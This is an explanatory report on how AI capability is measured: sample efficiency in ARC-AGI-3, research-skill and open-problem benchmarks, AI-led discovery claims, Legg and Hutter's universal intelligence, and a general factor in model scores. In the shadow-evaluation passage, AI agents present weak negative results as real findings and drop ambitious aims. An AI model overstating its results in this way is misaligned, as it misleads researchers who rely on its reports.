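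Sample efficiency is the number of examples that a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. ARC-AGI-1 fixes the number of examples at about three per puzzle and records whether the answer is right. Chollet suggested that a tester could instead keep supplying new examples and feedback until the learner could reliably solve any further case, then score the learner by the amount of feedback it had needed. He considered this a more direct measure of intelligence as he defines it.

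The result would depend on what counts as "reliably". Suppose one model reaches 90% accuracy after 5 examples and 99% after 500, while another reaches 90% after 50 and 99% after 100. The first model learns faster if the standard is 90%, but more slowly if it is 99%. The same difficulty arises with time horizons at 50% and 80% success, and it is why Chollet wants the standard fixed before anyone compares two learners.

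The reference point matters just as much when efficiency is measured in steps. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies a version of the ARC-AGI-3 score to AGI Maze, a benchmark with 106 targets. The paper has no calibrated human baseline, so its reference point is 70% of the benchmark's step budget for each target. With a budget of 100 steps, an agent that takes 70 or fewer gets full marks and one that takes all 100 gets 49%. If the reference point were 80%, the slower agent would get 64%. The paper describes the 70% figure as a pragmatic threshold, based on the AGI Maze team's own playthroughs, so a score of 100% doesn't mean an agent has reached human level.

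None of these counts separates learning from using what one has learned. A model's weights normally stay the same while it plays, so whatever it learns about a game is held in its context, the text available to it at that moment. Researchers call this in-context learning, and ARC-AGI-3 tests it mixed with planning. The foundation estimates the fewest actions someone who already understands a level needs to finish it. If that is 12 and a newcomer takes 20, the newcomer spent about 8 actions exploring and learning. Reporting the two parts separately would show whether a model learns quickly or just plans well, which the combined score doesn't.

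Continual learning means keeping what one has learned and building on it across many tasks. Chollet leaves it out of his formula for simplicity by having the system start every task from a blank state, though he says the formula could be extended to cover it. In ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, the model's notes last for a single game, so we couldn't tell even from a perfect score whether playing earlier games helps a model play later ones. To find out, a tester would have to present the games in sequence, let the model keep its notes, compare its early and late results, and then return to the first games to check for forgetting. This would measure something closer to what an employer expects of a new hire than anything in the current score. At least one composite index, the AGI Score, includes long-term memory as a separate component.

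### Does pretraining count as experience?

Before a model is tested on any of these games, it learns from text in a phase called pretraining. For a large model, this text runs to trillions of words, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. If pretraining counts as experience, even a model that solves a new game in ten moves may be a very inefficient learner.

One of Chollet's examples suggests that pretraining counts as experience. In it, the "intelligent system" is the training algorithm, and the finished network is just the program it produces. On this reading, the learner is the algorithm that trained GPT-6 Astra, not Astra itself. One could instead treat the finished model as the learner, which would make pretraining part of its priors. The formula adds priors to experience, so the knowledge lowers the score either way. Counting it as experience lowers the score further if the model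 absorbed the material slowly. But only relevant information counts, so having read a million recipes would barely lower a model's score on a maze.

ARC-AGI-3's score does not account for priors or pretraining. Instead, the foundation tries to make them irrelevant by using games that differ from existing games and from each other, and by making the private games deliberately different from the public ones. It also tries to keep systems prepared specially for the test off the official leaderboard.

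The foundation's earlier puzzles show how hard this is. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt didn't include the benchmark's name or its code for matching numbers to colours, but the model used that code in its reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this strongly suggests that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. The foundation believes that AI companies have, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that the models need to learn much less during the test.

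Companies could generate thousands of practice games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 too. OpenAI's assurance about its harness settings doesn't cover Astra's training data. The replays are some evidence that Astra was learning as it played. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact notation for the objects and rules of a game and used it to plan its moves. But Astra could have learned that habit from practice on similar games, and outsiders can't check without access to the training data.

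The human testers also brought experience that the score doesn't count, including years of using screens and, for many, presumably playing video games. Chollet argues that people inherit only a small amount of basic knowledge through evolution, but he agrees that they learn most of what they know during their lives. A strict measure would have to count this earlier learning for humans too.

Whether to count pretraining depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that wants to know how quickly Astra would learn unfamiliar software can ignore pretraining, just as an employer doesn't count a candidate's schooling as time spent learning the job. A researcher who wants to know whether today's training methods learn as efficiently as a human brain has to count it, and ARC-AGI-3 provides very little evidence on that question.

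## How would scientific discovery be measured?

A system could learn unfamiliar games quickly and still never discover anything people don't already know. Discovery also requires choosing a good question, noticing when an approach has failed and recognising an important result. Researchers have tried to measure discovery by testing research skills on problems with known answers, counting the open problems that AI systems solve, and estimating AI's share of the research in a real laboratory.

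### Tests of research skill

Most tests of research skill cover machine learning, where a program can often score the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys these tests, including the first five below. First Proof covers mathematics.

| Test | Task | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench (2025) | Enter 75 machine-learning competitions | A program, against human entrants' results |
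| RE-Bench (2025) | Solve seven research-engineering problems | A program, with human experts for comparison |
| MLR-Bench (2025) | Carry out research on 201 topics from academic workshops | Language models, using a marking scheme |
| PostTrainBench (2026) | Train small language models to answer questions better | A program, after a fixed time |
| MLS-Bench (2026) | Improve existing machine-learning methods | A program, against human experts' results |
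| First Proof, second round (2026) | Prove ten results that mathematicians have proved but not published | Human experts |

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) introduces a test of this kind for bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer.

First Proof uses problems from mathematicians' own research. The contributors had found short proofs but had never posted them online, so every problem is solvable and no model can have memorised the answer. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems, which produced 39 proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Two or three expert referees reviewed each proof without knowing where it came from. They judged correctness, novelty, clarity and citations, and could ask for revisions, as a journal would. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that seven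 of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

That result combines four systems, so any one of them may have done much worse. Even if a single system had solved seven of the ten problems, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the underlying success rates that fit the result) would run from 35% to 93%. More problems would narrow the interval, but mathematicians would have to supply them and referees would have to mark every new system's answers.

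These tests also don't measure how well a system chooses questions. Someone has already decided what is worth proving or improving, and in First Proof the system can assume that a short proof exists.

### Counting solved problems

A system can do very well on problems with known answers and still solve few open ones. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, but a pre-release version solved 3% of FrontierMath Erdős, a set of open problems that Epoch AI released in September 2026.

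The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems of widely varying difficulty. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website that catalogues them, picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He admits that another mathematician would have made a different list.

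A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 of computing and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Fixing the list in advance corrects a weakness of company announcements, because every model's success rate is calculated out of the same 68 items. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that people announce successes but not failures, so outsiders can't work out a success rate.

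Astra solved only two of the 68 problems, which gives it a score of 2.9%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 10%. This overlaps with the interval for a model that solved none, which runs from 0 to about 5%, because a model with a 5% chance of solving each problem would still fail all 68 about 3% of the time.

Two models can differ in ability even when their intervals overlap, so it helps to compare them problem by problem. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had different results on two conjectures, and Astra did better on both. If the models were equally good, one of them would do better on both half the time. Astra would have needed six wins and no losses to bring the chance of such a one-sided result below 5%.

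Adamczewski and Bloom's repeat attempts are more informative. They ran Astra again on the same conjectures, with larger budgets and some changes to its setup.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved conjectures 74 and 126 on every attempt, each time for less than $300. The other four models made a total of eight attempts on these two conjectures, all of which failed. Astra was almost certainly better at these particular problems, but we can't infer from two successes how it would do on another 68 problems of the same standard.

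The score also depends on the budget. Because of a pricing error, Astra's attempts in the official run continued past the $300 limit, and it disproved conjecture 1 for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count that success, but a $405 limit would have raised the score from two to three. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five solutions, at a cost of at least $44,000 each.

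It isn't always clear what counts as one discovery, either. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart are the same colour. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7, and Bloom's list has a separate conjecture for each. A proof that the answer is 6 would settle all three, so one discovery could raise Astra's score from two to five.

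Requiring Lean probably makes the scores too low. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem, which took 1.2 million lines to formalize in Lean. Most of the extra work came from a deep result that the 18-page version could cite but Lean's library lacked. A model could have the right idea but spend its whole budget before finishing the Lean proof.

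### How many discoveries are in 722 manuscripts?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a far larger batch of 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They fall into 372 groups of related results, and a group can include alternative proofs and consequences of the main result. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, which is about 156 if each group has one main result. The count is therefore 722, 372 or about 156, depending on whether one counts manuscripts, groups or computer-checked main results.

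These numbers don't give a success rate either. OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, three times Astra's score on Bloom's list. The two figures aren't comparable because OpenAI hasn't published the problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't judge how hard the whole set was. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself. A system that picks its own questions can favour those it can answer, though finding good questions would be a valuable research skill.

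The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The error was in one paper, but the other two depended on the same work. Because one error turned three apparent successes into failures, statistics that treat each manuscript as an independent trial would make the count of successes look more certain than it is.

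Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He worries about the proofs without a Lean version, and thinks some of them will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Human referees could check them, but at First Proof's rate of two or three referees per proof, 722 manuscripts would need 1,444 to 2,166 reports. Some of the manuscripts would also be hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

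Lean checks only the logic of a proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and decide whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier set of OpenAI proofs. Epoch AI's benchmark makes the match easier to confirm because the statements are fixed before any model starts work.

Even a correct proof doesn't show how the model found it. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it hasn't published the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until people can replicate the results with the model. The proof may be enough for mathematics, but to measure the model's ability we also need to know how much help it had and how many attempts it made.

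### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had discovered a new enzyme system somewhat similar to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. The agents were looking for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked out 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a string of short repeats beside one of the genes, in viruses that infect bacteria.

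A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding", according to a CNN report, Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. He had used Claude extensively in his research and shared unpublished material with it. Anthropic says it didn't train the model on users' conversations, and there is no established evidence that it used Mestre's work, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*.

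Whether the episode counts as a discovery by Claude depends on the rule for assigning credit. It counts if credit goes to whoever announces a result first, but if Mestre is right, it doesn't count under a rule that the result must be new to everyone. If the rule requires knowing what the system does, nobody has made the discovery yet, because the system's function is still unknown. One could also divide the credit. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the company's scientists gave the agents only high-level direction, but people chose the family of enzymes to search and carried out all the laboratory experiments.

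Scientists care about who was first, but whether Claude worked independently matters more for measuring its ability. If it found the repeats without any influence from Mestre's work, the search is as good evidence of its ability as if Mestre had never studied them. The evidence is much weaker if his notes influenced the result, even if Anthropic published first.

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, had missed. Finding forgotten papers is useful to mathematicians, but it's a different ability from proving a theorem.

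### How much of the research does AI do?

One can measure how much of the research AI does, rather than count results. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

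To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

One obvious concern is that Anthropic uses its own model to rate its own model. Human raters could recheck a sample, and Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. Even accurate ratings wouldn't show how much Claude improved, because the levels are ordinal. A small improvement could move many tasks from just below AL4 to just above it, so the rise from under 1% to 26% doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as capable.

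The index also measures how a company uses AI. If Anthropic slowed down and had people review more of the work, the share would fall even though Claude's abilities hadn't changed. Much research work, such as keeping experiments running, also isn't discovery.

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could handle an entire research question. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of a strong paper that wasn't yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's paper as a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

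In a trial based on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments for each paper. It did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors gave its papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

The agents proposed research directions close to those of the original authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and when AI reviewers criticised their papers, they mostly added caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on one of the same questions in different software, failed in similar ways.

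A result of none out of two is almost worthless as an estimate of the success rate, since its 95% interval runs from 0 to 84%. The reviews are better evidence, because they explain what went wrong and the same faults kept appearing. However, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Blind review avoids bias from knowing who wrote a paper, but it is noisy. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

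These rejections are compatible with Anthropic's 26%, because a model that can do the engineering but can't identify when a research question has been answered could still lead many tasks in a laboratory where people choose the questions and judge the results. Kirgis and colleagues plan more tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

### Rare successes of unequal value

Some fields produce enough successes to estimate a rate. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved hit rates above 20% when they designed proteins for 15 targets. The rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target, so a different choice of targets could change the average a lot. A hit rate also measures only one step in research, which may not lead to a discovery.

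Important discoveries are rarer, and their value varies widely. Erdős called conjecture 1, which dates to 1931, "perhaps my first serious problem". But many of the Erdős problems that AI solved before the benchmark existed were obscure, and Bloom says their solutions were straightforward modifications of known techniques. A plain count gives all these problems equal weight. Epoch AI tries to account for this in another set of open problems by sorting results into tiers of significance, based on mathematicians' opinions (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). The tiers rank results but don't show how many minor results are worth one major one.

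The value of a discovery may also take decades to become clear. CRISPR was at first known only as an odd repeat in the DNA of certain bacteria, and an index that scored discoveries in the year they appeared would have given it a very low score. The system that Claude found could turn out to be as important as CRISPR or to have no use.

Once someone publishes a solution to an open problem, it can enter the training data of later models, and solving the problem again is then weak evidence that a model can make discoveries. Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the benchmark's 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release. Epoch AI can remove the solved problems and compare all models on the remaining 51.

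The smaller set is less precise, since two successes out of 51 give an interval from about 0.5% to 13%. It is probably also harder, because AI systems tend to solve the easier problems first. Astra would score zero on it, because Epoch AI would remove every problem Astra has solved. Bloom could add new problems, but he would have to judge whether they were as hard as the old ones before anyone had solved them.

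## Can general capability be defined without choosing among abilities?

Every measure so far depends on a list that somebody chose, such as METR's tasks, the ARC Prize Foundation's games or Bloom's conjectures, and a different list could change the ranking. A more radical idea is to count an agent's performance in every possible task. The best-known version is universal intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reduced experts' informal definitions of intelligence to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned that phrase into a formula.

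### Reward in every environment

The formula treats any task as an exchange of signals. The agent (the system under test) chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, sees the coins, and gets a dollar if it guessed right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, a good agent detects this and changes its guess. The agent isn't told the goal and has to learn it from the rewards.

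Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that its rewards never add up to more than 1. There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones.

The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, which is the shortest-program length, in bits, that Chollet's formula also uses. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A trillion random coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the sequence itself will reproduce them. The complexity K of an environment is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that simulates it. An agent's universal intelligence is then the sum, over all environments, of

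2^(−K) × expected total reward

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The justification is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for preferring the simple answer.

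The results for simple agents are sensible. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it can only play chess. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run exactly, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, favours the simple ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

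### One bit can change the winner

Because program lengths depend on the language, Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program written in its own code. Switching machines changes K by a limited amount, because a translator of fixed length lets one machine run another's programs. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a change of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of 2^100.

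Much smaller changes can matter too. Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, A and B.

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | K on machine 1 | K on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5 | 6 |

On machine 1 the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A scores 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.2 + 1/32 × 0.2, or 0.281, and B wins with 0.291. On machine 2 the second and third environments are each one bit more complex, so the weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. The agents behave as before, but A now wins by 0.266 to 0.220. With equal weights, B would have won with an average reward of 0.80 to A's 0.47.

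Legg and Hutter acknowledge that agents' relative scores can change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some restriction on the machine there is no such guarantee. (A universal prior is a set of weights that gives every computable environment at least some share.)

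Suppose AIXI's first action would be "left" and somebody wants it to fail. They construct an environment in which going left gives zero reward forever and any other first action gives full reward forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight and all others the remaining 1%. AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. By the same method, a program that does nothing can score within 0.01 of the maximum.

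Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, so their proof doesn't show that reasonable machines would give such different results. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". One attempt to derive it from how easily machines can simulate one another failed because the calculation has no solution. Another option is to require that the machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. The toy example may be the more practical worry, because neither of its machines looks rigged.

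Practice might help. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, expect very powerful agents to score well on any machine if they can first train on sample environments. An agent that had encountered the trap in training would presumably learn not to go left. But its score would then depend on how much it had practised for the test, which Chollet's definition is meant to discount.

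### Attempts to build a usable test

A real test has to replace the uncomputable K with something computable and sample a limited number of environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, argue that sampling with Legg and Hutter's weights would work badly. The roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 or less would carry about 95% of the weight, so a genius who was poor at very simple things would get a low score. They propose several fixes.

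| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| K is uncomputable | Add the program's length to the logarithm of its slowest response time, over a limited number of steps |
| Some environments pay the same whatever the agent does | Keep only those in which the agent can always still affect its reward |
| Even a random agent accumulates positive rewards | Let rewards run from −1 to 1, balanced so that random play averages zero |
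| A fast agent can act at random until it is ahead, then stop | If it stops halfway through, count only the first half of its actions |

Their "anytime" test starts with very simple environments and short time slots, then adapts both to the agent. A tester can stop it at any moment and still have an estimate, which improves with more time. Ordinary adaptive exams base a question's difficulty on how earlier test-takers answered it. This test uses the complexity formula instead, so it doesn't need a population of similar test-takers, which would be hard to find for a new kind of machine.

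Some evidence suggests that complexity tracks difficulty for humans. Hernández-Orallo had earlier built a test from letter series of known complexity, such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and people's scores correlated highly with their results on a conventional IQ test. In interactive environments, complexity may not track difficulty as well. An environment could have a very complicated region that the agent reaches only through one particular sequence of 20 left-or-right choices. A random explorer would find it about once in a million tries, so the environment would seem easy to nearly everyone despite its high complexity.

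Legg and Veness avoid calculating complexity by writing programs with randomly chosen symbols. Each program acts as an environment. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so the sampling already gives them more weight, and an agent's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) is its average reward. Legg and Veness write the programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, and add an instruction for randomness. They discard any program that runs for too long, and run each of the others twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that a random agent scores zero.

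They tested a random agent and five learning programs. With 100,000 interactions per environment, the agents ranked in the order they expected, with MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, at the top. On shorter runs, MC-AIXI lost that position because it learns slowly. The ranking therefore depends on the length of the run as well as on the environments.

Small changes to the BF machine, such as a different number of symbols on its tape, made little difference to the results. This is mildly encouraging, but Legg and Veness tested only variations on one machine, which can't show what a quite different one would do. They point out that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour logical rules. The choice of machine therefore determines which abilities count most.

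All their test subjects were programs. They also describe an experiment in which Insa-Cabrera and colleagues (2011) compared people with tabular Q-learning, a simple algorithm that stores an estimated value for each action in each state and updates it as rewards arrive. Each environment had three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and the rewarding and punishing states changed along a fixed random path. The experimenters estimated each environment's complexity by how much gzip, a file-compression program, could shrink its description. People did no better than the algorithm.

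Taken at face value, this result puts an adult human level with a short program. Legg and Hutter had wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. Legg and Veness suspect instead that the environments' random patterns suited algorithms better than people. Their explanation is plausible, and the environments came from a small, hand-designed class, so the result is weak evidence against universal intelligence as a measure. It is better evidence that a test can follow the general idea closely and still miss most of what people mean by general capability.

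### Uncomputable, tied to reward and far from real work

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists incomputability as a major limitation of the definition. It suggests, as one remedy, the Speed Prior, a set of weights that also takes a program's running time into account. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians still define a random sequence as one with no regularities, even though nobody can check a sequence for every regularity. This is a good defence of the concept, but it is less help to somebody comparing two systems, because different approximations use different weights and nobody can compute the true scores to see which approximation is closest.

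Counting time also changes what the definition means. Legg and Hutter don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a very large table of stored answers. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that ignoring time makes building an intelligent system look easier than it is, since a program that slowly tried every possibility might count as intelligent. Their argument is better for practical comparisons, because an assistant that needs a century to answer is useless.

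Because the definition relies on reward, it is very general and works even for animals and machines that don't understand instructions. But it mixes the ability to work out what the task is with the ability to do it. Legg and Hutter note this difficulty in animal experiments, and it applies equally to their own measure. A new employee can ask what the boss wants, and an environment could in principle give its instructions in English. But a program that produces sensible English is long, so such environments would have almost no weight.

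The same is true of most tasks people care about. Suppose the shortest program for a game of chess against a competent opponent takes 1,000 bits. Its weight would be 2^(−1000), which has 301 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit, so learning to play perfectly would have no visible effect on an agent's score.

Legg and Hutter could answer that they never wanted a measure of human concerns. Memory and arithmetic once seemed like hallmarks of intelligence, and both turned out to be trivial for machines. Someone who wants to include human concerns can change the weights. Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex reference machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, to make likely environments resemble the real world. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give complex environments more influence. They also discuss a proposal to drop every environment below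 some minimum complexity, but they see no clear way to set the minimum, and weak agents need the easy environments. All these changes make the measure more relevant to human concerns by bringing back somebody's judgement about what matters.

### Why the weights can't be avoided

Occam's razor was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Even people who accept the principle have reason to object, because it is advice about which explanation to believe, and it doesn't follow that success in a simple world is worth more than success in a complicated one. The principle also doesn't single out Legg and Hutter's formula. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention weights that fall much more slowly as complexity rises, and these would also favour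 simple environments.

Dropping the preference for simplicity isn't neutral either. Critics of universal intelligence have cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows, roughly, that all methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight. Legg and Hutter correctly answer that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because its weights are uneven. But this means the measure depends on uneven weights to tell agents apart.

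Leike and Hutter prove that when the set includes all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. If two agents act differently in some situation, there is an environment that leads them both to that situation, then rewards either one forever and gives the other nothing. Each agent therefore does better than the other in some environment, so which is better overall depends on the weights.

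Universal intelligence is thus a composite index with infinitely many components. It includes every computable environment, caps the total reward in each at 1, and adds up the results, so success in simple environments can make up for failure in complex ones, as it did for A on machine 2. The choice of prior determines the weights. Readers of a practical index can look up the weight given to mathematics and dispute it, but nobody can calculate the exact weights in Legg and Hutter's formula.

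## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together enough for one number to describe them?

Legg and Hutter's formula still requires a choice of weights, but in practice the choice might not matter much. If every system that was better at mathematics were also better at coding, memory and everything else, any set of positive weights would rank the systems in the same order. Whether AI systems come close to this is an empirical question, and psychologists have studied the same question about people for over a century.

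### Spearman's g

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern, in which scores on all the tests correlate positively with each other, the positive manifold. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other. The average correlation between mental tests in people is about 0.45 to 0.50. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.5, the person who scores higher on one test, out of two chosen at random, will also score higher on the other about two times in three.

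Spearman proposed that a single latent variable, which he called g for general intelligence, explains the pattern. As a statistical finding, g is well established. It accounts for about 40 to 50% of the differences in people's test scores, and it helps predict how they do at school and at work. The g scores from independently built sets of tests also correlate above 0.95.

Psychologists still disagree about what produces it. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and later researchers have suggested processing speed or a particular network in the brain. In all these views, a single cause raises or lowers performance on every test.

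Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that mental tests could correlate without a general ability causing it, because each test draws on many small processes and different tests share some of them. If the mind has 100 unrelated small abilities and each test uses a random 50, two tests share about 25 abilities and their scores correlate at about 0.5. That is close to the correlation between people's scores on real tests, although the example includes no general ability.

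A third explanation is mutualism, which holds that abilities help each other grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more mathematics from textbooks, and the practice mathematics gives in following an argument makes harder books easier to read. Abilities that were unrelated at first could become correlated in this way.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of scores, from psychological g, a cause of them. Psychometric g is like a stock-market index, which describes movements in share prices but doesn't cause them. Thomson's theory and mutualism accept that g summarizes scores but deny that a single general ability causes them. For AI, the shared cause could be the design that nearly all language models have in common. The models also learn from much the same text, and later ones are better at almost everything, so their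 scores might correlate without a single general ability.

### How principal component analysis works

Researchers often use principal component analysis to find out how well one number summarises many scores. It gives each model a weighted total of its test scores, with the weights chosen so that the total captures as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how much the models differ. This total is the first component. The second is another weighted total, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variance, and so on.

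If two tests are rescaled to have the same spread and have a correlation of 0.8, the first principal component is the sum of the two scores and accounts for 90% of the variance. The second is the difference between them and accounts for the other 10%. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would account for 50%.

More generally, if there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

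(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 62.5% of the variance in four tests but only 51% in forty. A higher percentage from fewer tests is therefore not necessarily stronger evidence of a general factor.

Even random scores have a largest principal component, so researchers use a check called parallel analysis. They generate random data of the same size and keep only the components of the real scores that are larger than chance would usually produce. Many also use factor analysis, a related method for analyzing only the variance the tests share. Neither method can explain why the scores rise together.

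### AI models have a positive manifold too

In an early large study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac compared models' scores on 12 tests. For the final version, they took 3,862 models from a public website in March 2024 and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, both higher than the figures for people.

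Part of the difference comes from the tests. Nine of the 12 used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically the same test. Many of the tests were also very long, which reduces noise and raises correlations. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, still well above the human figure. None of the tests covered spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac considered their tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems acceptable at best. They declined to call the factor general intelligence, partly because it might reflect what the models had been taught.

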